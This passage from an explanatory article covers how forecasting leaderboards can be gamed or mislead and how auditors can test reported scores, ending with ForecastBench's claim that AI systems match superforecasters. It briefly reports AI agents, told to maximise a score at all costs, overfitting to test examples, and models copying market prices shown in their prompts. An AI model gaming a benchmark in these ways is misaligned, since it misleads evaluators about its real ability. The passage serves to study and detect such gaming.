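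The simplest version assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a team holds.

Publishing results by category weakens the protection too. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent every question to one of two models at random, and the final entry combined the successful submissions by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only new records for the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard published task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten.

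On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut false winners from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with a separate score for each task. Larger margins also hid real improvements. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Evidence from ordinary use is mostly reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over 100 Kaggle contests that found little severe *overfitting*, meaning improvement on the test questions that doesn't carry over to new ones. The organisers of a US research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models checked repeated submissions for overfitting and found none, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

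AI agents could make many more submissions than people do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks and found no overfitting when the agents saw ordinary scores. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far did at least as well on unseen data, so an organiser may lose little by publishing less. When the researchers instead gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 successive best models scored more than 10% better on those examples than on unseen ones.

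### When old scores help with new events

The random-list attack gains nothing on new events that are independent of the ones already scored, so the combined list that reached 61% would drop back to 50% on the next block. A rolling benchmark that scores each question once, on forecasts made before the outcome, is therefore well defended against this attack. Forecasters can still legitimately use past scores to learn about base rates and overconfidence.

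Most forecasting outcomes are public, unlike the answers to a hidden test set. Forecasters can therefore usually compute their own scores, so withholding the official ones does little to prevent steering. Withholding them matters more when the outcomes come from private data or when scores appear before the questions resolve.

Earlier results are more useful when questions overlap. In the version of ForecastBench that Karger and colleagues presented in April 2025, half of the 1,000 questions in each round were combinations of two other questions, and the database questions covered eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. This overlap doesn't help an entrant within a sealed round, but the results are relevant if a later round returns to the same subject. Questions can also be linked by a common cause, as when a surprise rise in inflation changes the odds on interest rates, share prices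 and the next election. An evaluator who treats all these questions as independent will underestimate how much of a score is luck.

#### Provisional scores

While a market question is open, ForecastBench's provisional penalty is the squared difference between the entrant's forecast and the crowd's. If the crowd's forecast is the correct probability, this penalty ranks entrants in the same order as their expected final penalties. It can mislead when an entrant knows more than the crowd. For example, if the crowd forecasts 60% and the true chance is 90%, an entrant who forecasts 90% gets a provisional penalty of 0.09 and one who copies the crowd gets 0, even though the first entrant has the lower expected final penalty.

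| Forecast | Provisional penalty | Expected final penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, from an informed entrant | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60%, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.18 |

A team that adjusts its system to improve the provisional score will learn to copy the crowd. If the rules also let it answer the same open question again, it can immediately use what it has learned to revise its forecast. Organisers who want to show progress early can publish one provisional figure for a whole block and exclude it from the official ranking.

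Delaying scores also limits how quickly entrants can react to them. FutureX, a live benchmark with a new set of questions every week, releases results about two weeks after entrants submit their forecasts, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). An entrant has therefore answered at least one more set before receiving its results for the first.

### Lucky winners

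A system can also come first without adapting to anything, if enough systems enter. Suppose the systems are equally good and luck moves each one's Brier score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of three will look about 0.004 better than it is, and the best of 20 about 0.009. If one company owns all 20 and publishes only the best result, readers can't tell that the others existed.

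This has happened on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is unsurprising, since the margins of error were about 20 points each way, but a company free to choose would have published the higher rating. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

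Choosing a system by its public score can also mean choosing the wrong one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a Kaggle record in which the submission with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private questions. The submission with the best private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844.

Large tournaments have the same problem even if everyone enters only once. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with about 100 events and many entrants. A more accurate forecaster was likely to beat a less accurate one head to head, but the overall winner was less likely to be among the very best than one would expect, because middling forecasters far outnumber excellent ones and any one of them can win by luck.

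An organiser can warn readers by stating the smallest difference between systems that a test on the data can reliably detect. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), which studies forecasts of data series such as sales or temperatures, finds that no forecasting leaderboard does this. In the earlier example, two systems' penalties typically differ by 0.1 on each of 500 independent events. The true average difference must be at least about 0.0125 for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This figure would be larger if the events had shared causes.

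### Betting on one uncertain event

An entrant can improve its chance of ranking first by gambling on an event that affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about 2025 in September 2024, before the American presidential election. An honest system would estimate each answer under each possible winner, then average the estimates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A system designed to top the table would instead treat one candidate's victory as certain. If that candidate wins, it will beat the honest system on many questions.

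They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every event in a set has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance. They use the logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking:

| Forecast for every event | Brier score if the chance is 2/3 | Brier score if the chance is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

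The honest forecaster has the best average score, but with enough events almost never comes first if both gamblers enter. Adding events that depend on the same toss makes this more certain. The Brier score still rewards honesty on average, but a prize for first place rewards answers that maximise the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers this way. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same incentive in tournaments that pay only the top few places. Paying entrants in proportion to their scores would remove this incentive.

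If many systems enter with different biases, the top one may have got there by being overconfident in the direction that turned out to be right, even if nobody gambled on purpose. Paleka and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether current models bet consistently in this way, since their answers to related questions often conflict.

Scoring forecasters over several separate periods makes a gambler easier to detect, because the gambler must guess anew on each period's uncertain events. In the coin example, a gambler beats the honest forecaster's average only by guessing right in more than three quarters of the periods. The chance of this is 50% with one period, 19% with five and about 5% with ten. In a large field, a gambler could still win by luck, since two or three out of 50 independent gamblers would typically finish ahead of the honest forecaster after ten periods.

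The forecast dates must change along with the questions. If a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, for one set of questions about early 2025 and another about late 2025, a single correct guess about the election can improve both scores.

### Choosing the release rules

The available rules solve different problems, and most of them hide something that honest entrants or readers would like to know.

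| Rule | Limits adapting to feedback? | Limits lucky winners? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay scores | Yes, until release, if outcomes are also hidden | No | Teams discover faults late |
| Publish one score per block | Partly | No | Nobody can see which topics a system handles badly |
| Round scores | Only if the rounding is very coarse | Slightly, by turning near-ties into ties | Real differences disappear |
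| Publish only clear improvements | Yes, on reused questions | Slightly | Small real improvements stay hidden |
| Limit entries | Yes, on reused questions | Yes | Teams can test fewer ideas |
| Score a final set once | Yes | Only if teams name their entry first | The questions can't be used again |
| Use several separate periods | No | Yes | Results take months or years |

Delays and rounding help less on a rolling benchmark with public outcomes than they do on Kaggle. Rounding coarse enough to stop the random-list attack would also hide the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score that forecasting studies often report. Limits on entries are more useful. ForecastBench accepts at most three from one email address, although a team with several addresses could get around this. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could also use extra accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions,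 which would make the main account look better when scores are measured against the crowd.

Scoring a final question set only once prevents entrants from adapting to its answers, but if the organiser also uses that set to pick the winner from a large field, the winning score will partly reflect luck. The organiser can avoid this by choosing a finalist on earlier blocks of questions and reporting the finalist's score on a new block. The new block should include questions from several periods, with separate forecast dates. If it covers only one period, a finalist that gambles as in the coin example still has an even chance of beating an honest forecaster.

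## Testing a reported score with forecasters that have no skill

Someone who receives a finished score can't change the timetable or the release rules behind it, but can still test it. The auditor needs a list of the events, with each forecast and its date, each outcome and the date it became public, and the reference forecast. The audit then has four steps:

1. Run simple forecasters that know nothing about the events through the same timetable and scoring.
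2. Exchange the system's forecasts at random among comparable events, and see how much its Brier score worsens.
3. Compare the system with the reference forecast event by event.
4. Check whether there were enough independent questions to detect a difference of the size claimed.

If the publisher releases only a total or a calibration table, the auditor can't get beyond the first step.

### Control forecasters

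A *control forecaster* is a fixed rule that uses only past results or numbers supplied with the question. Five controls cover most of the problems described so far.

| Control | What it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last outcome | 100% if the latest visible event happened, 0% if it didn't |
| Track the running rate | The share of recent events in the same category that happened |
| Correct the running error | The running rate plus a tenth of the shortfall so far |
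| Extend the count | The count so far plus the usual rate for the remaining days |
| Copy the price | The market price or any other forecast supplied with the question |

Each control may use only the results that an entrant could see at the time. In a series of sealed blocks, a control can therefore update only between blocks. The rule that repeats the last outcome then forecasts 0% or 100% for every event in a block and usually misses the total badly, so the error-correcting rule is the better control. The auditor should choose a handful of controls and their settings in advance, because the best of 50 controls would score well partly by luck.

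If a control matches the reported score, that score is not evidence of skill on single events. For example, on the earlier record of 1,000 events whose rate rose from 20% to 60%, a control that tracks the latest 50 results has a Brier score of 0.207, so a system that scored 0.205 would be barely ahead of it.

In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) scored forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and compared each forecaster with the closing betting odds. They included several controls, one of which was a defensive forecaster that used only each team's results in the current season.

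| Forecaster | How much worse its Brier score was than the odds' (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
| Each team's adjusted win percentage | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
| Constant 50% | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| Defensive forecaster | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

The betting odds were the most accurate forecaster of the decade, and the defensive forecaster did no better than saying 50% every time. Comparing total forecast wins with actual wins can reverse this order. Choe and Ramdas list the forecasts for the 2019 World Series, in which the Washington Nationals won four of seven games. The defensive forecasts add up to 3.52 wins, the constant 50% forecasts to 3.50 and the betting odds to 2.79, so the betting odds were furthest from the actual total. Seven games are weak evidence of anyone's ability.

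### The shuffle test

A control shows how well a forecaster can score without skill. The shuffle test instead uses the system's own forecasts to check whether it mattered which event received which forecast. The auditor takes a sealed block of comparable events, keeps the outcomes fixed, and randomly reassigns the same forecasts among the events.

The predicted total can't change, because the forecasts are the same numbers in a different order. To see what happens to the Brier score, expand the square:

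Brier score = (1/N) Σ f² + (1/N) Σ o² − (2/N) Σ f × o

Shuffling affects only the last sum. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every event receives the average forecast f̄, so the average of (1/N) Σ f × o is f̄ × ō, where ō is the share of events that happened. The Brier score therefore rises on average by

2 × [(1/N) Σ f × o − f̄ × ō] = 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The covariance is positive if the events that happened tended to receive higher forecasts than the events that didn't. It is zero for a forecaster who gives every event the same forecast, and shuffling those forecasts cannot change the score.

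In the earlier 20-event example, the sorting forecaster gave 70% to eight events, of which six happened, and 20% to twelve, of which two happened. The average of f × o is (6 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2)/20 = 0.23. Subtracting the product of the average forecast and the average outcome, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, leaves a covariance of 0.07. Shuffling the forecasts raises the Brier score by twice the covariance on average, from 0.16 to 0.30, but leaves the predicted total at 8.

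A split of the Brier score that Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviewed and illustrated with forecasting data makes the same point:

Brier score = variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance + (f̄ − ō)²

For the sorting forecaster this is 0.06 + 0.24 − 0.14 + 0 = 0.16. Shuffling removes only the 0.14. Comparing totals measures only the final term, which shuffling can't affect. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) regroups the terms to show that a perfect forecaster's predictions must have the same average and spread as the outcomes and correlate perfectly with them. Matching the total meets only the first of these three conditions.

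The auditor also needs to know how often chance would do as well. In the example, a shuffle equals or beats the real score only if at least six of the eight 70% forecasts are assigned to events that happened. That occurs in 1,945 of 125,970 arrangements, or 1.5%. If there are too many arrangements to list, the auditor can draw 999 at random, count those that score at least as well as the real one, add one for the real arrangement and divide by 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this kind of calculation is valid if the data are *exchangeable*, which here means that without skill every arrangement would be equally likely. The block has to be sealed because, if forecasts depend on earlier outcomes in the same block, some arrangements are more likely than others even for a forecaster with no skill.

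A large rise in the Brier score after shuffling shows that the forecasts and outcomes were related, but not that the probabilities were good. Suppose the sorting forecaster had said 100% and 0% instead of 70% and 20%. Shuffling would then raise the score by 0.28, twice as much as before, even though the score before shuffling would be worse, at 0.20 instead of 0.16.

#### Which events to shuffle together

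If the auditor shuffles all 1,000 events from the record with the changing rate, a forecaster that knows only the current rate appears to have skill. Its Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.28, because shuffling pairs some 20% forecasts with events from the period when 60% happened. Shuffling within each half doesn't change the score, because every forecast in a half is the same. Mixing categories with different event rates causes the same problem as mixing periods, as in Hamill and Juras's example of two imaginary islands. They quote the statistician William Cochran, who wrote in 1954 that researchers should combine tables of results only if the event is equally likely in each.

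Blocks should therefore contain events from the same category, with the same forecast date and a similar time left to run. To test for knowledge beyond a market price, the auditor can group events by price and shuffle only among those that the market put, for example, between 60% and 65%. A system that copied the price would then show almost no rise. Narrow blocks may hold only a few events each, but many of them together can provide a good test, as long as some events in a block happened and others didn't.

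Adjusting for category with a formula, instead of shuffling within categories, can introduce a different error. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) studies scores that rank each forecast and each outcome against other observations. Using the same observations for both rankings can make them appear related when the forecast contains no information. In a simulation where the forecasts had no skill, a category-adjusted test of this kind wrongly found skill in 402 of 1,000 data sets. Using separate observations for the two rankings reduced this to 41.

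#### When events depend on each other

Shuffling forecasts freely overstates the evidence of skill when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a block has ten questions that all depend on an election in France and ten that all depend on one in Japan. A forecaster gives 80% to the French questions and 20% to the Japanese ones, and all the French events happen and none of the Japanese ones do. The Brier score is 0.04, and free shuffling raises it to 0.34 on average. Only one of the 184,756 possible arrangements scores as well as the original, but the forecaster made only two guesses. If the auditor instead swaps the forecasts between the two groups as wholes, there are only two arrangements, so the original score would come up half the time by chance.

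*Permutation inference for the general linear model* gives the general rule that exchanges must preserve the dependence between observations. Depending on the data, this can mean shuffling within groups, exchanging whole groups, or both. *Multi-level block permutation* finds that such restrictions control false positives even when the dependence is strong, but make real effects somewhat harder to detect. Auditors can't exchange groups of different sizes, but they can keep one randomly chosen question from each group.

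### Comparing with the reference event by event

The shuffle test can find skill in a system that is still worse than the reference. To measure the system's edge, the auditor takes the *paired difference* on each event, which is the reference's penalty minus the system's:

d = (r − o)² − (f − o)²

Here r is the reference forecast, and a positive d favours the system. The average of d is the edge in Brier score.

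Pairing helps because some questions are hard for everyone, and that shared difficulty cancels when one forecaster's score is subtracted from the other's. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same 1,501 Polymarket questions, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. The separate intervals for the two models' scores overlap. Judging by the published intervals, testing the models on different questions would have required about three times as many questions per model for the same precision.

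#### A test that allows repeated checks

On a rolling benchmark, people will look at the comparison every time new results arrive, but an ordinary significance test assumes that the auditor chose the number of events in advance and looks only once. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 events. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms 12% of the time when the auditor also checked after 150, 300 and 450 events and stopped at the first significant result.

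Their alternative is a betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of wealth and bets against the claim that the reference is at least as good as the system on every event. Before each outcome, the auditor stakes part of the current wealth, here 30%. If the reference does better on that event, the auditor loses the stake. If the system does better, the auditor wins

stake × (amount by which the system did better ÷ amount by which it would have done worse had the outcome been the opposite)

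These odds are fair if the event's probability is halfway between the two forecasts, because both then have the same expected penalty. If the reference is at least as good as the other forecast, the auditor can't expect to make money.

| Event | Reference | System | Outcome | Paired difference | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 1 | +0.16 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
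| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0 | +0.20 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 1 | +0.24 | 1.45 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 0 | −0.24 | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0 | +0.03 | 1.05 | 1.67 |

On the first event, the system's penalty is 0.09 and the reference's is 0.25, so the system did better by 0.16. If the event hadn't happened, the system would have done worse by 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The multiplier is therefore 1 + 0.3 × 0.16/0.24 = 1.20.

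The auditor rejects the claim if wealth ever reaches 20. A gambler who starts with one unit and never has favourable odds has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% even if the auditor checks after every event. A wealth of 1.67 after five events is very weak evidence against the claim.

The stake can vary from event to event, but the auditor must set it before seeing the outcome. Suppose the reference always says 50%, the system always says 70%, and 70% is correct. The best stake is then a quarter of current wealth, and reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 140 events on average. The earlier rule requiring a 20-fold margin over a published program needed only about 36 events here, because it relied on the program's probabilities being right.

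Late results complicate the betting because the auditor can't reinvest money from a bet that is still open. If outcomes arrive ten events late, Henzi and Ziegel's method runs ten separate accounts, each betting on every tenth event, and averages their wealth. For a sealed block, the auditor can multiply wealth once by the average of all the events' multipliers. This remains valid when the events in the block depend on each other.

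Because the betting test allows continued checking, it is less likely than an ordinary test to detect a real difference in a fixed number of events. However, the two approaches mostly led to the same conclusions in Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts at four European airports.

#### Better sometimes or better on average

A win in this game shows only that the system beat the reference on some events. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster that is slightly better than the reference every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, although nobody should prefer it.

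They therefore test the average difference up to each point in time. Their method produces an interval after every event, and with 95% probability every interval contains the true average difference at that time. The auditor can say that the system has been better on average once an interval lies entirely above zero. The width of the intervals depends on how much the paired differences vary, and the method doesn't assume that the events come from a stable source. On the Frankfurt rain data, Choe and Ramdas found strong evidence that one method had beaten another at some point between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average.

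### How many questions an audit needs

If the paired differences have a standard deviation s, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, known as 80% *power*, the true edge must be about 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

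n = (2.80 × s ÷ edge)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15, an edge of 0.01 needs about 1,760 questions.

| True edge in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,060 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 |
| 0.02 | 440 |
| 0.04 | 110 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. For scale, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities has an edge of 0.01 over a reference that is always ten percentage points off.

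A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic, since the intervals Li and colleagues report for five pairs of models imply values between about 0.13 and 0.21. With standard deviations in that range, testing for an edge of 0.01 takes between 1,300 and 3,500 questions. An evaluator can estimate the standard deviation from an earlier block, and should allow for more questions if they plan to check results repeatedly.

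Questions that share a cause provide less evidence than their number suggests. If they come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the number of questions needed rises from 1,760 to about 3,350. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 6,500. If the differences in each group are identical, only the number of groups matters. Another question about the same election therefore adds much less information than one about something else.

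Leaderboards for time-series forecasts have this problem. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* examines GIFT-Eval, which ranks 128 systems on 97 test configurations. These come from only 28 datasets, and scores on configurations from the same dataset tend to rise and fall together. The smallest difference the leaderboard can reliably detect is 6.8 places in average rank, while neighbouring systems in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

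The same paper uses a test for grouped data. If two systems are equally good, the score differences from any one source could just as easily have had the opposite signs. The auditor reverses the signs of all the differences from randomly chosen sources, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces an edge as large as the observed one. This works for groups of unequal size, but it can't make up for having too few sources. With five sources there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the probability from a one-sided test can't be below about 3%.

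### What a failed audit means

If a control matches a system's total, the score fails the audit and is not evidence of skill, but the individual forecasts may still be good. In the ten-day rain example, the rule that repeats the last outcome matches Forecaster B's total of 3.0. Yet shuffling B's forecasts would raise their Brier score from 0.046 to 0.286 on average, because B could tell wet days from dry ones.

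A small test will also miss most real edges. With 200 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, a system with a true edge of 0.01 fails to reach significance about 85% of the time. The auditor should therefore publish the interval for the edge with the verdict. An interval from −0.01 to 0.03 doesn't establish whether the system has an edge, but one from −0.002 to 0.002 rules out any edge larger than 0.002 over that reference on questions of that kind.

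| Headline measure | Control that matches it | How the problem shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total close to actual total | Repeat the last outcome, or correct the running error | The Brier score is no better than the base rate's | Score single events in a sealed block |
| Low calibration error | Track the running rate | Forecasts barely differ within a block, and shuffling changes little | Report the Brier score and the edge over a reference as well |
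| Pass on a published test | Defensive forecasting aimed at that test | The system passes but has no edge over the reference | Require a margin over the reference, and keep some checks secret |
| Low Brier score, or high skill score against a constant | Track the running rate in each category | The advantage disappears within blocks matched on category and date | Use a reference that knows the category and recent results |
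| Accurate forecast of a running count | Extend the count | Accuracy comes mainly from the last few days | Fix common forecast dates, and give the reference the same count |
| Accuracy close to the market's | Copy the price | The paired differences from the price are close to zero | Collect forecasts before showing the price, and test the edge over it |

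## What current live benchmarks measure

Several live benchmarks already seal forecasts at a deadline, score each event separately and use market prices as a reference. They support different claims because they differ in what entrants can see and whom they are compared with. ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval are central to the dispute over whether AI systems now forecast as well as the best human forecasters.

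### How ForecastBench works

Each fortnightly round has 250 *dataset questions* and 250 *market questions*. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public records. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on the two types of question.

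Each round is a sealed block of questions with a 24-hour answering window, so entrants can't use results from a round to adjust their other forecasts in it, or wait until a running count is nearly complete. They see results between rounds, but using later forecasts to offset earlier errors doesn't help, because the score penalises each forecast separately.

The design doesn't stop an entrant from using someone else's forecast, and on market questions the organisers supply one. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, entrants to the main "tournament" leaderboard receive each market question with its market price. The price is typically ten days old, because the organisers draw up the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. A separate "baseline" leaderboard tests models without prices, search or other tools.

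#### Adjusting for difficulty

Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, and a raw Brier score would favour those who got easy ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due. If m is the market price that day, the adjusted penalty is

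(f − o)² − (m − o)²

A negative adjusted penalty means the entrant did better than the market. If the market says 60%, the entrant says 75% and the event happens, the adjusted penalty is 0.0625 − 0.16 = −0.0975. The adjusted penalty is the paired difference from the audit with its sign reversed, so it preserves the incentive to be honest.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the organisers fit a statistical model in which each penalty is the sum of a forecaster term, a question term and noise. This lets them compare forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as other forecasters link them through shared questions. Suppose people beat model X by 0.03 in 2024, and model Y beats X by 0.03 in 2026. The method then rates Y and the people as equal. This works only if X is as good in 2026 as in 2024, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. ForecastBench therefore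 excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

The 50-day wait before a new system enters the main leaderboard makes its first official score less noisy, but some noise remains. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites the institute's own stability analysis, in which only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions were still there later.

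#### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index* instead of a Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, wanted a scale on which higher is better and the units are not squared probabilities. Unlike the Brier score, the index is not strictly proper. The paper said it was, but a reader pointed out the error and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed.

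The error appears with a single event that has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who honestly says 70% gets an index of 70 if the event happens and 30 if it doesn't, for an average of 58. A forecaster who says 100% gets 100 or 0, for an average of 70. Calculating the index for each question and then averaging would therefore produce a badly flawed score. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears when the organisers average many penalties before taking the square root. With 250 independent events like this one, the forecast with the best expected index differs from 70% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The institute also says that the problem doesn't affect its ranking.

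### Parity with superforecasters

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected language models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

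The finding of parity came in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

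These p-values don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Dominus calculated 95% intervals for how far each beat the market on market questions, and these can be used to estimate roughly how large a difference the test could miss. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's is −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The two answered different questions, so their uncertainties combine, and the difference of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012. The true gap would have to be about 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of finding it. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

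The comparison includes little human data. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026. The overall score gives those 57 questions the same total weight as 521 dataset forecasts, many of which concern the same question on different dates. The other 33 market questions could still shift the result, and the shift probably wouldn't be random, because questions that resolve "yes" tend to do so early.

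#### The objection from Good Judgment

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later the same month, objects that the institute compared steadily improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The company adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

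The age of the human forecasts matters less for the market half, because each adjusted penalty compares a forecast with the market price from the same day. The superforecasters' margin over the market in 2024 therefore doesn't depend on a chain of models. But markets may have become harder or easier to beat since then, and the superforecasters may have improved.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions. The AI system matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied on market-based trackers. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters' Brier score on that event was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times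 a year, so this is weak evidence of a general edge.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. Good Judgment's complaint about solitary forecasts would also apply to that round if the institute repeats the 2024 format.

### Beating the displayed price

A system can match superforecasters without adding any information to the market price. Bastani and colleagues noticed in 2025 that several models had copied the prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of the 122 were identical to the displayed price. GPT-4.5 was then the top model on market questions, ahead of newer models.

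Dominus asks what score a copier would get. To turn adjusted scores into a Brier Index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of the market questions, C, before taking the square root:

Market index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. An entrant who submitted the exact due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The displayed price is older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 on 3,175 resolved questions, against 0.0767 for the due-date price. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to C gives an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. The second column below converts each index back to a Brier score.

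| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Displayed price, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's top system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench gives its own models the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, the models do little better than if they had answered 50% every time. With it, they do far better, but still worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. These models lack the research tools that outside teams add, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest entrants.

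The parts of this calculation, including the ten-day delay and the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty, match ForecastBench's published description. The scores are Dominus' own calculations from the benchmark's code and data, and they apply to only one date. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the newer questions were harder and raised C. The copier line falls for the same reason, so it is comparable only with scores from the same day.

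#### Testing 527 entries

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the adjusted score, which compares them with the newer due-date price. An entrant who copied the displayed price would fall short by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, could be among the 442. A simple count against the displayed price is less lopsided, with 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) at or below the copier line, though it doesn't allow for luck.

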